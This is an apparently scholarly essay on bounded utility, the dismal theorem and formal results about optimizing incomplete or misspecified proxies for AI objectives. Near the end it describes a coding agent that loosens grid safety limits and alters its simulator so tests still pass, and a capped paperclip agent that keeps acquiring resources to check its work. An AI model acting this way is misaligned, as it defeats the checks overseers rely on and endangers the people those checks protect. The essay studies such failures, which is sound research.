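Parfit compares outcomes that are certain, while Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar view of suffering by considering risk. Reversing their definition of timidity, they call a theory negatively timid if it sometimes ranks a harm as no better than a slightly less probable one, however much larger the less probable harm is. Under expected utility theory, this is equivalent to utility having a lower bound. They are especially skeptical of such a bound because each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before.

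A lower bound also makes people seek risks when all the likely outcomes are terrible. Suppose the utility of x years of misery is −(1 − exp(−x/1,000)), which starts at 0 and never falls below −1. Someone must choose between 5,000 years of misery for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of 50,000 years and a 1% chance of none. The certain misery has a utility of −0.993 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.990, so they should take the gamble. This holds even if the misery could last 10^80 years instead of 50,000, because the extra years would barely lower the utility.

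The gamble looks terrible, since it makes a much longer period of misery almost certain in return for a small chance of escape. Moving the bound only changes the figures. If the formula divided by one billion instead of 1,000, the same person would face the same choice between 5 billion years and 50 billion. But for short periods, the bound has hardly any effect. According to the formula, one year of misery for certain and a 50% chance of two years are almost equally bad, as they would be without a bound.

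One could defend a lower bound on utility by separating value from utility. On this view, the thousandth year of misery is as bad as the first, but people may still prefer a gamble that offers some chance of avoiding misery altogether. Beckstead and Thomas point out that expected utility theory allows this, because utility can be a curved function of value. This answers the complaint that years of misery don't become less bad, but only by accepting extreme risk-seeking as reasonable. The defense doesn't work in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which represents attitudes to risk by adjusting the probabilities and uses utility only to measure how good or bad the outcomes are.

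Tail discounting leads to even stranger choices. It implies that creating 10^80 miserable lives with a probability just below the discounting threshold is no worse than creating one with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas don't think this view is tenable.

### When remote harms decide everything

People who reject a lower bound on utility must accept negative recklessness. For any guaranteed harm, however great, and any positive probability, however small, they must rank some larger harm at that probability as worse than the guaranteed one.

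The devil's trades from the previous section show how this happens if we replace happy life with misery. Suppose someone faces one year of certain misery, and each trade makes the misery ten times longer but slightly less likely. Each trade looks bad, and someone whose utility falls by the same amount with every year of misery would refuse them all. Yet after 50,000 trades, the chance of any misery would be less than one in 10^21. This person chooses a year of certain misery over an almost certain escape because the small remaining risk is of 10^50,000 years of misery. They would even choose a million years of certain misery over that risk.

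An upper bound makes the problem worse. Suppose that no benefit can raise utility by more than 1 million happy days, but that every day of misery lowers it by 1. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^18 days of misery then lowers expected utility by 1 million, so no benefit can outweigh this risk. If utility were unbounded in both directions, a large enough benefit could. With only an upper bound, a large enough harm can determine a choice however small its probability, which is not true of any benefit.

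Expected utility can fall without limit even as success becomes almost certain. Suppose that k grows as an optimizer becomes more powerful, and that the optimizer reaches a state with a utility of 0 with probability 1 − 1/k and a state with a utility of −k² otherwise. At k = 1,000, the chance of success is 99.9% but expected utility is −1,000, and both the chance of success and the expected loss keep growing with k. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* rules out such cases for the score that the optimizer maximizes by requiring both that the expected score approach its maximum and that a high score become almost certain. When the score is bounded, each requirement implies the other. But neither applies to the true utility function, so expected true utility can still fall without limit if that function has no lower bound.

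Beckstead and Thomas add that negatively reckless people will have trouble with infinite harms. Reversing their argument about infinite benefits implies that any positive chance of an infinite harm is worse than any certain finite harm. They note that in the positive case, the main reason not to smoke might be to live long enough for someone to discover a way of providing infinite value. A person who feared infinite misery and saw no comparable good would instead have to worry about living too long.

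Negative recklessness is therefore at least as troubling as the risk-seeking that a lower bound produces. The judgment that additional misery is always equally bad is easier to accept than any judgment about a one-in-10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years. But under expected utility theory the first judgment implies one of the second kind, so a person who relies on the first has to accept both.

### Constant relative risk aversion

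Economists often use utility functions with an upper bound and no lower bound for reasons that have little to do with ethics. They want a simple description of how a person's willingness to take risks depends on consumption, the value of the goods and services the person uses. The usual measure is relative risk aversion:

−c × u″(c)/u′(c)

Here c is consumption, u′(c) is the utility gained from a little more of it, and u″(c) is the rate at which that gain changes as consumption rises. If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption, a person who accepts a gamble that might double or halve their consumption will accept it whether they are rich or poor.

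Suppose the coefficient is always 2. Then u″(c)/u′(c) = −2/c, so u′(c) must be proportional to 1/c². Up to a positive affine transformation, utility is therefore −1/c. Other coefficients give other shapes:

| Relative risk aversion | Utility | As consumption approaches 0 | As consumption grows forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2√c | approaches 0 | rises without limit |
| 1 | log(c) | falls without limit | rises without limit |
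| 2 | −1/c | falls without limit | approaches 0 |

Every coefficient above 1 gives utility an upper bound but no lower bound. With a coefficient of 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility by 0.5, and further growth can add at most another 0.5. Cutting consumption from 1 to 1/100 lowers utility by 99, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches 0.

These functions work well for ordinary risks but have extreme consequences when consumption could fall close to zero. Suppose a person with a consumption of 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of being left with a millionth of it. Their expected utility is about −2, the same as if they had a consumption of 1/2 for certain, so they would be willing to give up half their consumption to remove the risk. If the bad outcome left them with a billionth of their consumption, they would be willing to give up 99.9%.

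### The dismal theorem

In that example, the probability of disaster was known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) considered what happens when people have to estimate how uncertain the future is.

In his model, future consumption is e^Y times present consumption, so negative values of Y mean that the world becomes poorer. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, very low values of Y are so rare that expected utility is finite. But if people have to estimate the variance from limited data, they can't rule out that it is much larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible variances gives a distribution with fat tails. The probability of an extreme fall then shrinks only as fast as some power of Y, while the loss of utility grows exponentially. Nobody has enough experience of a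 much hotter planet to know how bad the damage might be.

The expected loss diverges in an example where present consumption is 1, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, and there is a 99.9% chance that nothing changes. For every n of at least 1, the chance that consumption falls below 1/e^n is 1/(1,000n³).

| n | Consumption falls below | Probability | Expected loss from such falls is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
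| 1 | 37% of today's level | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 1/22,026 | 1 in 1 million | 0.022 |
| 20 | 1/485 million | 1 in 8 million | 61 |
| 30 | 1/10.7 trillion | 1 in 27 million | 396,000 |

The expected loss is at least as large as every number in the last column. Those numbers grow without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. Dividing all the probabilities by a million would not change this, because the large numbers would still appear further down the table.

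Weitzman himself calculates how much present consumption people should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. This depends on expected marginal utility, the average utility gained from that extra unit, which becomes infinite in his model for any positive coefficient of relative risk aversion. He doesn't take the infinity literally, and sets a minimum for future consumption, which he connects to the amount people would pay to avoid a small chance of extinction. The amount people should give up is finite for every positive minimum, but it grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. He called this result the dismal theorem.

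In Weitzman's model, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the loss becomes arbitrarily large only across a series of worlds with lower and lower minima. Weitzman measures these minima by the logarithm of consumption. Unlike the theorem, his model contains no optimizer, and a small chance of extreme poverty is enough to cause the loss.

### Nordhaus's reply and bounded alternatives

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires both fat tails and a utility function in which the utility gained from a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought such a function had unacceptable consequences. People with this function would spend almost everything they had to deflect an asteroid that had a minute chance of reducing consumption to zero.

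There is also little evidence for how utility behaves when consumption is so close to zero. Economists estimate relative risk aversion from choices such as buying insurance or investing, in which people risk a modest part of their consumption. The infinite result depends entirely on assuming that the same formula holds at a millionth of today's consumption, far outside the range these choices cover.

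Weitzman accepted that there are many ways to remove the infinity, but he argued that the result would then depend on which one was used. The exchange continued in his *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and in a symposium, where Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to any particular statement of them.

Other economists changed the utility function. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* derives conditions on utility that keep expected utility and expected marginal utility finite even when risks are heavy-tailed. If consumption can have any distribution, expected marginal utility is sure to be finite only if marginal utility has an upper limit. The utility function −1/c fails this requirement because its marginal utility, 1/c², grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A limit on marginal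 utility also gives utility a lower bound, because utility can then fall only by a finite amount as consumption falls to zero.

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto utility*, proposed a function that meets these conditions:

u(c) = 1 − (λ/(c + λ))^k

Both λ and k are positive. Utility is 0 when consumption is 0 and never reaches 1. Relative risk aversion is (k + 1)c/(c + λ), which rises from 0 at zero consumption towards k + 1 at high consumption. With k = 1, the function is a positive affine transformation of −1/(c + λ), so if λ is small, it implies almost the same choices as −1/c at ordinary levels of consumption, but utility stays finite as consumption falls to zero.

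According to *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, economists must either exclude fat-tailed distributions or use bounded utility, the same choice that the St Petersburg game poses. The article proposes several utility functions bounded both above and below, and links such bounds to relative risk aversion that increases with consumption.

A bound makes the answer finite but doesn't determine it. In the example with fat tails, people with a consumption of 1 would give up the following shares to remove the risk:

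| Utility | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| −1/c | none above 0 | any share short of everything |
| −1/c | 1/485 million | 98.6% |
| −1/c | 1/22,026 | 3.7% |
| −1/(c + 0.000001) | 0 | about 30% |
| −1/(c + 0.01) | 0 | about 0.5% |

All five cases use the same probabilities and nearly the same attitude to everyday risks. They differ only in their assumptions about extreme poverty, yet the answers range from half a percent to almost everything. Nordhaus is right that the infinite loss comes from the formula, but Weitzman's concern remains because the size of the loss still depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

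### Where the theorem on incomplete objectives applies

The economists' function also satisfies the compactness condition. Suppose a person consumes two goods and gets utility −1/c from each, where c is the amount consumed. If x and y are the logarithms of the two amounts, true utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), the same function used earlier with the happiness and beauty budget. Suppose also that the possible states are those with x + y ≤ 0, so that more of one attribute eventually requires less of the other.

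To check the condition, take the affordable states with a utility of at least u. Utility here is always negative, so there are no such states if u is 0 or more. Otherwise, let K = −u. The requirement that utility be at least u is then

exp(−x) + exp(−y) ≤ K

Both terms are positive, so neither can be greater than K, which means x ≥ −log(K) and y ≥ −log(K). Since x + y ≤ 0, x can't exceed −y, which is at most log(K), and the same goes for y. All the states therefore lie in a square that runs from −log(K) to log(K) in each direction, so the set is bounded. It is also closed, because utility and cost are continuous, so the condition holds.

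This example also meets Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simpler test, which the example of happiness and beauty failed. Utility and resource use are both sums with one term per attribute, and one more unit of either attribute always uses one unit of resources. The utility gained per unit of resources is exp(−x) for the first attribute and exp(−y) for the second, and each shrinks towards 0 as its attribute grows.

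Suppose the world starts at x = y = 0, the best feasible state, with a utility of −2. An optimizer that maximizes x alone lowers y to its minimum. If the minimum is −10, the world ends at x = 10 and y = −10, with a utility of about −22,026. The damage can be great even if the minimum isn't very low. Utility is guaranteed to fall below −100 if y can fall below about −4.6, whereas beauty had to be able to fall below −104.32 in the earlier example. Utility is guaranteed to fall below −1,000,000 if y can fall below about −13.8.

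Other utility functions give very different results with the same constraint and the same optimizer:

| True utility | At x = y = 0 | At x = 10, y = −10 | Compactness condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−x) − exp(−y) | −2 | −22,026 | holds |
| x + y | 0 | 0 | fails |
| exp(x) + exp(y) | 2 | 22,026 | fails |

The last function has a lower bound but no upper bound, and under it, pushing one attribute to an extreme is an excellent idea. Under x + y, people lose nothing because the gain in one attribute exactly offsets the loss in the other. The optimizer takes the world to the same state in all three cases, but that state is a disaster only under the first function.

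Whenever the compactness condition holds, true utility has an upper bound but no lower bound among the feasible states, leaving aside the attribute minima. It has an upper bound because the extreme value theorem guarantees a best feasible state. It has no lower bound because Neth's proof that the condition rules one out also works for the feasible states alone. Even x + y, which has no bounds over all conceivable states, has an upper bound but no lower bound among the feasible states of the happiness and beauty example, where the budget limits it to about 6.64.

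The reverse is not true. The compactness condition requires that a plentiful attribute eventually stop making up for a scarce one, and an upper bound on overall utility doesn't ensure this. For example, a true utility of −exp(−(x + y)) has an upper bound and no lower bound, but it equals −1 everywhere on the line x + y = 0, however far apart x and y are. The line extends forever, so the condition fails.

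A limit on happiness combined with unlimited suffering does ensure it. Suppose that producing ten units of happiness always causes at least one unit of suffering. If h is happiness and s is suffering, the constraint is h ≤ 10s. Let true utility be

10(1 − exp(−h/10)) − s

Happiness can add at most 10 to utility, and each unit of suffering subtracts 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require true utility to increase with every attribute, so in their terms the second attribute is freedom from suffering, −s. The minimum of −s depends on how much suffering is possible.

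The compactness condition holds here too. If utility is at least u, suffering s can't exceed 10 − u, so happiness h can't exceed ten times that amount. h can't be very low either, because the exponential term would be too large, and s can't be very low unless h is too.

An optimizer told to maximize happiness at first raises true utility from 0, with no happiness or suffering, to about 6.7, with about 23 units of happiness and 2.3 of suffering. After that, the extra happiness is worth less than the suffering it causes. If suffering can reach 100 units, the optimizer ends with 1,000 units of happiness and a true utility of −90. If suffering can reach 10,000 units, true utility ends at −9,990.

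If suffering also has diminishing importance, we can replace s in the formula for utility with 1,000(1 − exp(−s/1,000)). Suffering can then never subtract more than 1,000 from utility, and the compactness condition fails, but the optimizer still produces exactly as much suffering as before.

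## What optimizing a proxy does when utility is bounded below

In the last example, limiting how much suffering could lower utility did not reduce the suffering the optimizer produced. The same is true of any incomplete proxy, because the optimizer's end state depends only on the proxy and on which states are feasible.

Utility can also be bounded without changing whether people regret the result, because increasing transformations such as the logistic function keep all states in the same order. The two conditions Neth proposes to replace the compactness condition can therefore hold whether or not utility is bounded.

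### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth calls the weaker condition Minimal Balance:

*In every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.*

By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if the optimizer's path converges, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in the final state. Minimal Balance implies that any such state has lower utility than the best feasible state.

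To make the condition plausible, Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over shared resources. A reasonable settlement would give something to at least one party that the proxy ignores. But the condition can fail if an omitted attribute takes a lot of resources to increase and matters little. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the resource constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The best feasible state has x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58. An optimizer that maximizes y alone chooses the same state, so ignoring x does no harm even though the example satisfies the compactness condition.

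The stronger condition is Actual Balance:

*Some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum has a lower true utility than the starting state.*

The optimizer's final state has that attribute at its minimum, so it is worse than the starting state. Because true utility is continuous, it must fall below its starting level at some point and stay there. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have that attribute at its minimum.

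In the happiness and beauty example with beauty's minimum at 0, a state without beauty has a true utility of at most 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the world that starts at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but fails for the one that starts at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4. Minimal Balance holds for both because the best state has a beauty of about 3.32.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose knowledge, z, is a third attribute, true utility is x + y + z, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24. The world starts with each attribute at 2, for a utility of 6. A world without beauty could reach a utility of 7.05 by dividing its resources between happiness and knowledge, so Actual Balance fails for beauty and, by symmetry, for knowledge. But an optimizer that maximizes happiness alone reduces both beauty and knowledge to their minima and ends with a utility of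 4.46. Harm follows whenever the starting state is better than every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their minima.

Neth defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so that losing something important altogether would outweigh any gain elsewhere. How plausible this is depends partly on what the optimizer can achieve. Suppose that, in the world that starts at x = y = 3, the optimizer also finds resources that raise the budget from 20 to 65. Maximizing happiness now leads to x = 6 and y = 0, which is exactly as good as the starting state, and any larger budget would make the result better than the starting state. But the best feasible utility also rises, to 10.04, so the shortfall from the best state grows from 2.40 to 4.04. A more capable optimizer can therefore make people better off than they are now while leaving them further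 below the best they could have had.

Both conditions assume less about utility than the compactness condition does. Neth proves that Minimal Balance still holds under any transformation of utility that keeps the same best feasible states, even one that reorders all the others. Actual Balance still holds under any strictly increasing transformation, because it only compares states with the starting state. Someone who thinks utility is only a ranking can therefore accept that optimizing a proxy does harm without taking a view on whether utility is bounded.

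### The size of the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the harm. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the final state, and assume that only one feasible state maximizes the proxy. Then

ideal proxy loss = (highest feasible true utility) − u(s*)

actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

The ideal loss is the utility lost relative to the best state, and Minimal Balance makes it positive. The actual loss is the utility lost relative to the status quo, and Actual Balance makes it positive. If the effort of discovering and optimizing true utility would reduce utility by less than the ideal loss, people should make that effort instead of using the proxy.

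Increasing transformations preserve the sign of each loss but not its size. The table compares four true utility functions for the world that starts at x = y = 3, where u = x + y and s is the logistic function. The optimizer maximizes happiness alone in every case.

| True utility | At the start | At the end | In the best state | Actual loss | Ideal loss | Actual loss ÷ largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
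| u | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 1.75 | 2.40 | 2.7 |
| s(u) | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 9.9 |
| s(2(u − 5)) | 0.881 | 0.182 | 0.964 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 8.4 |
| s(10(u − 6.3)) | 0.047 | almost 0 | 0.969 | 0.047 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The last three functions all lie between 0 and 1 and rank every state in the same order, but they represent different preferences between gambles. Moving from the starting state to the end state lowers utility by about 1% of the range under s(u) and 70% under s(2(u − 5)). Under s(2(u − 5)), the move is therefore as bad as a 70-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting almost the worst conceivable state instead of almost the best, compared with a 1.2-point increase under s(u).

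A loss that is small relative to the whole range can still matter if it is large relative to the possible gain. Under s(u), the loss is a tiny fraction of the range but about ten times the largest possible gain, because the best state is barely better than the starting state. Someone deciding whether to risk the loss for a chance of the gain should be about as cautious under s(u) as under s(2(u − 5)). Under s(10(u − 6.3)), they should be willing to take large risks, because the starting state is already close to the bottom of the range.

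For any three different numbers between 0 and 1, some bounded increasing function assigns the lowest to the end state, the middle one to the starting state and the highest to the best state. The actual loss can therefore be any fraction of the range and any multiple of the largest gain, even though utility is bounded.

### Objectives that pass a test

The proxies discussed so far omit an attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and three colleagues consider other mistakes. Every value function in the paper's main results is bounded. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function, g, passes some test of similarity to the human value function, f, and then deploy it to optimize the world for g. A proxy here is any function that passes the test, whether or not it leaves something out.

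The agent's optimizing power is a number, k. At k = 0, the agent does not change the probabilities of the possible states. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and as k grows without limit, the agent becomes almost certain to bring about a state with nearly the highest possible g. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which makes the probability of each state proportional to its initial probability multiplied by exp(k × g).

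Cross and colleagues call g "η-catastrophic" if the expected human value ends up at or below a level η as k grows without limit. This must hold for every initial distribution that gives all states nonzero probability, and for every optimizer that fits the description above. If η is the lowest human value of any possible state, they call g "catastrophic".

The definition is demanding because it must hold for every optimizer. Suppose g gives its top score to two states, the best and the worst by human standards. Some optimizers would choose the best state, so g isn't catastrophic, though relying on it would be unwise. The definition is also lenient in one way, because the worst possible state need not be terrible. If every possible state had a human value between 0.8 and 0.9, optimizing a catastrophic proxy could reduce human value by at most 0.1. Like Neth's conditions, full catastrophe depends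 only on the ranking of states, so a proxy that is catastrophic for f is also catastrophic for any continuous increasing transformation of f.

### One wrong score in a finite world

The simplest version of the model has finitely many states, and f and g both score them on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The test limits the fraction of states on which f and g disagree to β.

If humans don't consider any state perfect, and don't value all states equally, some catastrophic proxy passes the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means the test allows at least one wrong score. The proof gives the worst state a score of 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the worst state has the highest score and the agent heads for it. If β is smaller, the test allows no wrong scores, so g must equal f.

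Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. Each train can go straight or turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. If all four states are equally likely at first, a Boltzmann optimizer with k = 10 causes a crash 70% of the time, and one with k = 50 does so 99.3% of the time. Expected human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 with k = 10 and to 0.006 with k = 50. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and the researchers would have to rule out an error in every one of them.

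Perfect states, those with a human value of 1, make the threshold less strict. If humans assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if β is at least (m + 1)/N, where m is the number of perfect states and N is the total number of states. The agent can't score the worst state above 1, so if it gives a perfect state a score of 1, some optimizer could settle on that perfect state. A catastrophic proxy must therefore undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a bad one. If the humans valued going straight at 1 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic proxy would need two wrong scores out of four.

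An agent can still do great harm without meeting the definition of catastrophe. If crashing is wrongly given a score of 1, the same as going straight, a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities ends up causing a crash half the time, even if every other score is correct.

### Passing any accuracy test short of perfection

Cross and colleagues then consider a continuous world, in which n numbers between 0 and 1 describe a state, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a closed space. Both f and g are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The test draws states at random from any probability density and requires the probability that f and g differ by more than α to be less than β.

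They prove that for every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test, so passing can't guarantee safety however small α and β are.

To construct g, the proof first flattens f slightly so that it stays a little above 0 and a little below 1. It then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at a state where human value is 0, and a narrow dip that reaches 0 somewhere else so that g has the required range. Outside the spike and the dip, f and g differ by less than α. Making the spike and dip narrow enough keeps the chance of sampling a state in either of them below β. The spike contains the only state with a score of 1, so a powerful enough optimizer ends up there.

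For example, let a state be a number x between 0 and 1, and let human value be x itself. Set α to 0.01 and β to one in a million, and draw the samples uniformly. We can give the proxy a spike of width 0.0000003 next to x = 0 and a dip of twice that width around x = 0.5. A million random samples would miss both about 41% of the time. The table shows what a Boltzmann optimizer does with this proxy if all states are equally likely at first.

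| Optimizing power k | Chance of ending in the spike | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007% | 0.997 |
| 3,000 | 6% | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At k = 1,000, the agent gives people almost everything they want, and nothing in its results suggests a problem. With five times as much power, it brings them almost to the worst possible state. Good results from a weaker optimizer are therefore not much evidence that a stronger one with the same objective would be safe.

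The theorem has an exception when only one state has a human value of 0 and the researchers are certain to test that state. In that case, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic. But for every η above 0, some η-catastrophic proxy still passes, because its spike can be right next to the worst state.

### Limiting the largest error

The spike gets through because the test limits how often g is wrong, while the optimizer seeks out the places where g is too high. A limit on the largest error would work better. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound on the loss from optimizing any proxy. In a simple form, with x* the best state according to f and x̂ the best according to g, it is

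f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [largest value of g − f in any state]

The first bracket is how much g underestimates the best state, and the second is its largest overestimate of any state. The bound holds because g(x̂) is at least g(x*), so f(x*) − f(x̂) is at most [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]. If g is never wrong by more than 0.01, the loss relative to the best state is at most 0.02. In the spike example, g overestimates the worst state by 1, so the bound allows a total loss.

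In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the research, Cross agrees that limiting the largest error would exclude the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit. A change in a tiny region can completely alter the largest error, and sampling is unlikely to find that region. Researchers would have a better chance if they knew that neither the utility nor the proxy could change faster than a certain rate, because checking the error on a fine enough grid would then bound it everywhere. But a grid with ten points along each of n dimensions has 10^n points, far too many to check when n is even a few dozen.

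The error must also be small compared with what the agent can achieve. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pursue a final goal with a very large reward, M, but doing so commits it to long periods in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it assigns a reward of M/20 to a stepping stone on the way to the goal. By staying at the stepping stone forever, the agent gets an average proxy reward of M/20, more than it could average by pursuing the goal. So an error of only a twentieth of the largest reward is enough to make the agent abandon the goal.

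### Proxies that include every attribute

The last test that Cross and colleagues consider guarantees that the agent cares about everything people care about. Human value is again a continuous, strictly increasing function of several attributes. The agent's value function is also continuous and strictly increasing in those attributes, but it may weigh them differently. Cross and colleagues call such a function a tradeoff proxy.

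The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the feasible region is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or less. (The frontier here includes states on the edge of the region that the agent can only approach.)

One half of the proof is simple. A tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute, so its best state must be on the frontier. If every frontier state has a human value above η, the proxy can't be η-catastrophic. For the other half, Cross and colleagues show that for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks that state above all others. So if people would hate a certain frontier state, some objective that includes everything they value leads an optimizer to it.

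In the happiness and beauty example, the frontier is the part of the curve 2^x + 2^y = 20 between the points where one attribute is 0. Suppose the proxy is wx + y, which weights happiness w times as much as beauty.

| Weight on happiness, w | Happiness at the end | Beauty at the end | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

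A proxy with a weight of 4 leaves people exactly as well off as they were at x = y = 3. Any higher weight makes them worse off, and weights of 19 or more have the same result as ignoring beauty. Including an attribute in the proxy therefore protects it only if it gets enough weight. But slightly wrong weights do little harm here, and no tradeoff proxy can bring true utility below 4.25, even though the feasible state with no happiness or beauty has a utility of 0.

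A tradeoff proxy can take human value to its lowest feasible level only if the feasible region has an unusual shape. The region must contain a state that, compared with any other state in the region, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. For instance, suppose the region is a thin diamond with corners at (0, 4), (4, 0), (1.8, 1.8) and (2.2, 2.2). If human value is x + 2y, the best state is (0, 4), with a value of 8, and the worst is (4, 0), with a value of 4. The proxy 2x + y reverses the weights and is highest at (4, 0).

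Cross and colleagues say that regions of this kind are not very natural. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes them, except in the trivial case of a single feasible state, because an attribute above its minimum can always fall. Every state on the frontier is therefore better than some other feasible state, so none is the worst. Partial catastrophes are much easier to produce. In the paper's restaurant example, an agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

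### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies to suit people well if the test is strict enough. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Machine learning seems to favor simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and Cross notes that choosing a suitable language can make the probability as high or as low as one likes.

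Marklund and colleagues try to go further and show that bad objectives are the normal case. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the value of a policy chosen without any information about the world or human preferences. For instance, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value people can expect if a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what they want. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing of worth.

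Staying at or above the threshold requires an objective that contains enough information about what the designer wants. If T is the threshold, Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits must be at least

(1/a) × [T log₂(T/P) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − P))]

Here P is the expected value of pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the worlds it might face, and a is the highest such probability for any outcome. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide for many alternatives.

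With T = 0.5, P = 0.001 and a = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with modern training datasets. Marklund and colleagues get an impossible amount because they assume that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket to reach even one terabyte with T = 0.5, P would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. So the argument depends on an unrelated objective having almost exactly zero expected value, with hardly any variation.

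The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real training relies on the opposite, since a system that learns that people dislike one blackout can infer that they would dislike others. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The requirement then depends on how likely it is that the agent can reach each group. Marklund and colleagues argue that reaching a group may be no easier than reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for a group as broad as "the power stays on".

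Marklund and colleagues give an example of how an objective can fail even when its designers understand the general aim. A coding agent manages an energy grid, and its objective rewards it for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could correct either fault, but only if they noticed it before the blackout. The theorem covers only objectives that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment, and they suggest that continual feedback could greatly reduce how much the designers need to specify in advance.

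## Bounding the machine's objective instead of human utility

Designers who can't give a machine the right objective might at least give it a limited one. They could ask for ten paperclips instead of as many as possible, or cap the score the machine can earn. Such a cap bounds the proxy, which the designers choose, but not true utility, which depends on what people prefer.

### A capped proxy with an uncapped loss

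Take the world that starts at x = y = 3, and let beauty, y, have a minimum of −100. An optimizer that maximizes happiness, x, lowers true utility, x + y, from 6 to about −95.7. If the designers replace the proxy x with the logistic function of x, which never exceeds 1, the optimizer still chooses the same state, because the new proxy ranks the states in the same order. People still lose about 101.7, and they would lose more if beauty had a lower minimum. The catastrophic proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* are also bounded.

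A hard cap instead makes the proxy equal x up to 4 and stay at 4 above that. Every feasible state with happiness of at least 4 then gets the top score, including x = 4, y = 2, which is as good as the status quo, and x = 4, y = −100, which has a true utility of −96. The cap removes the incentive to destroy beauty for a little extra happiness, but the proxy still doesn't penalize destroying it.

### Ten paperclips and the pursuit of certainty

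In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even a hard cap may not make a machine stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent's expected utility is its probability of success. Even after it seems to have made ten paperclips, it can always raise that probability a little by checking more, so it might keep taking resources for equipment to check its work.

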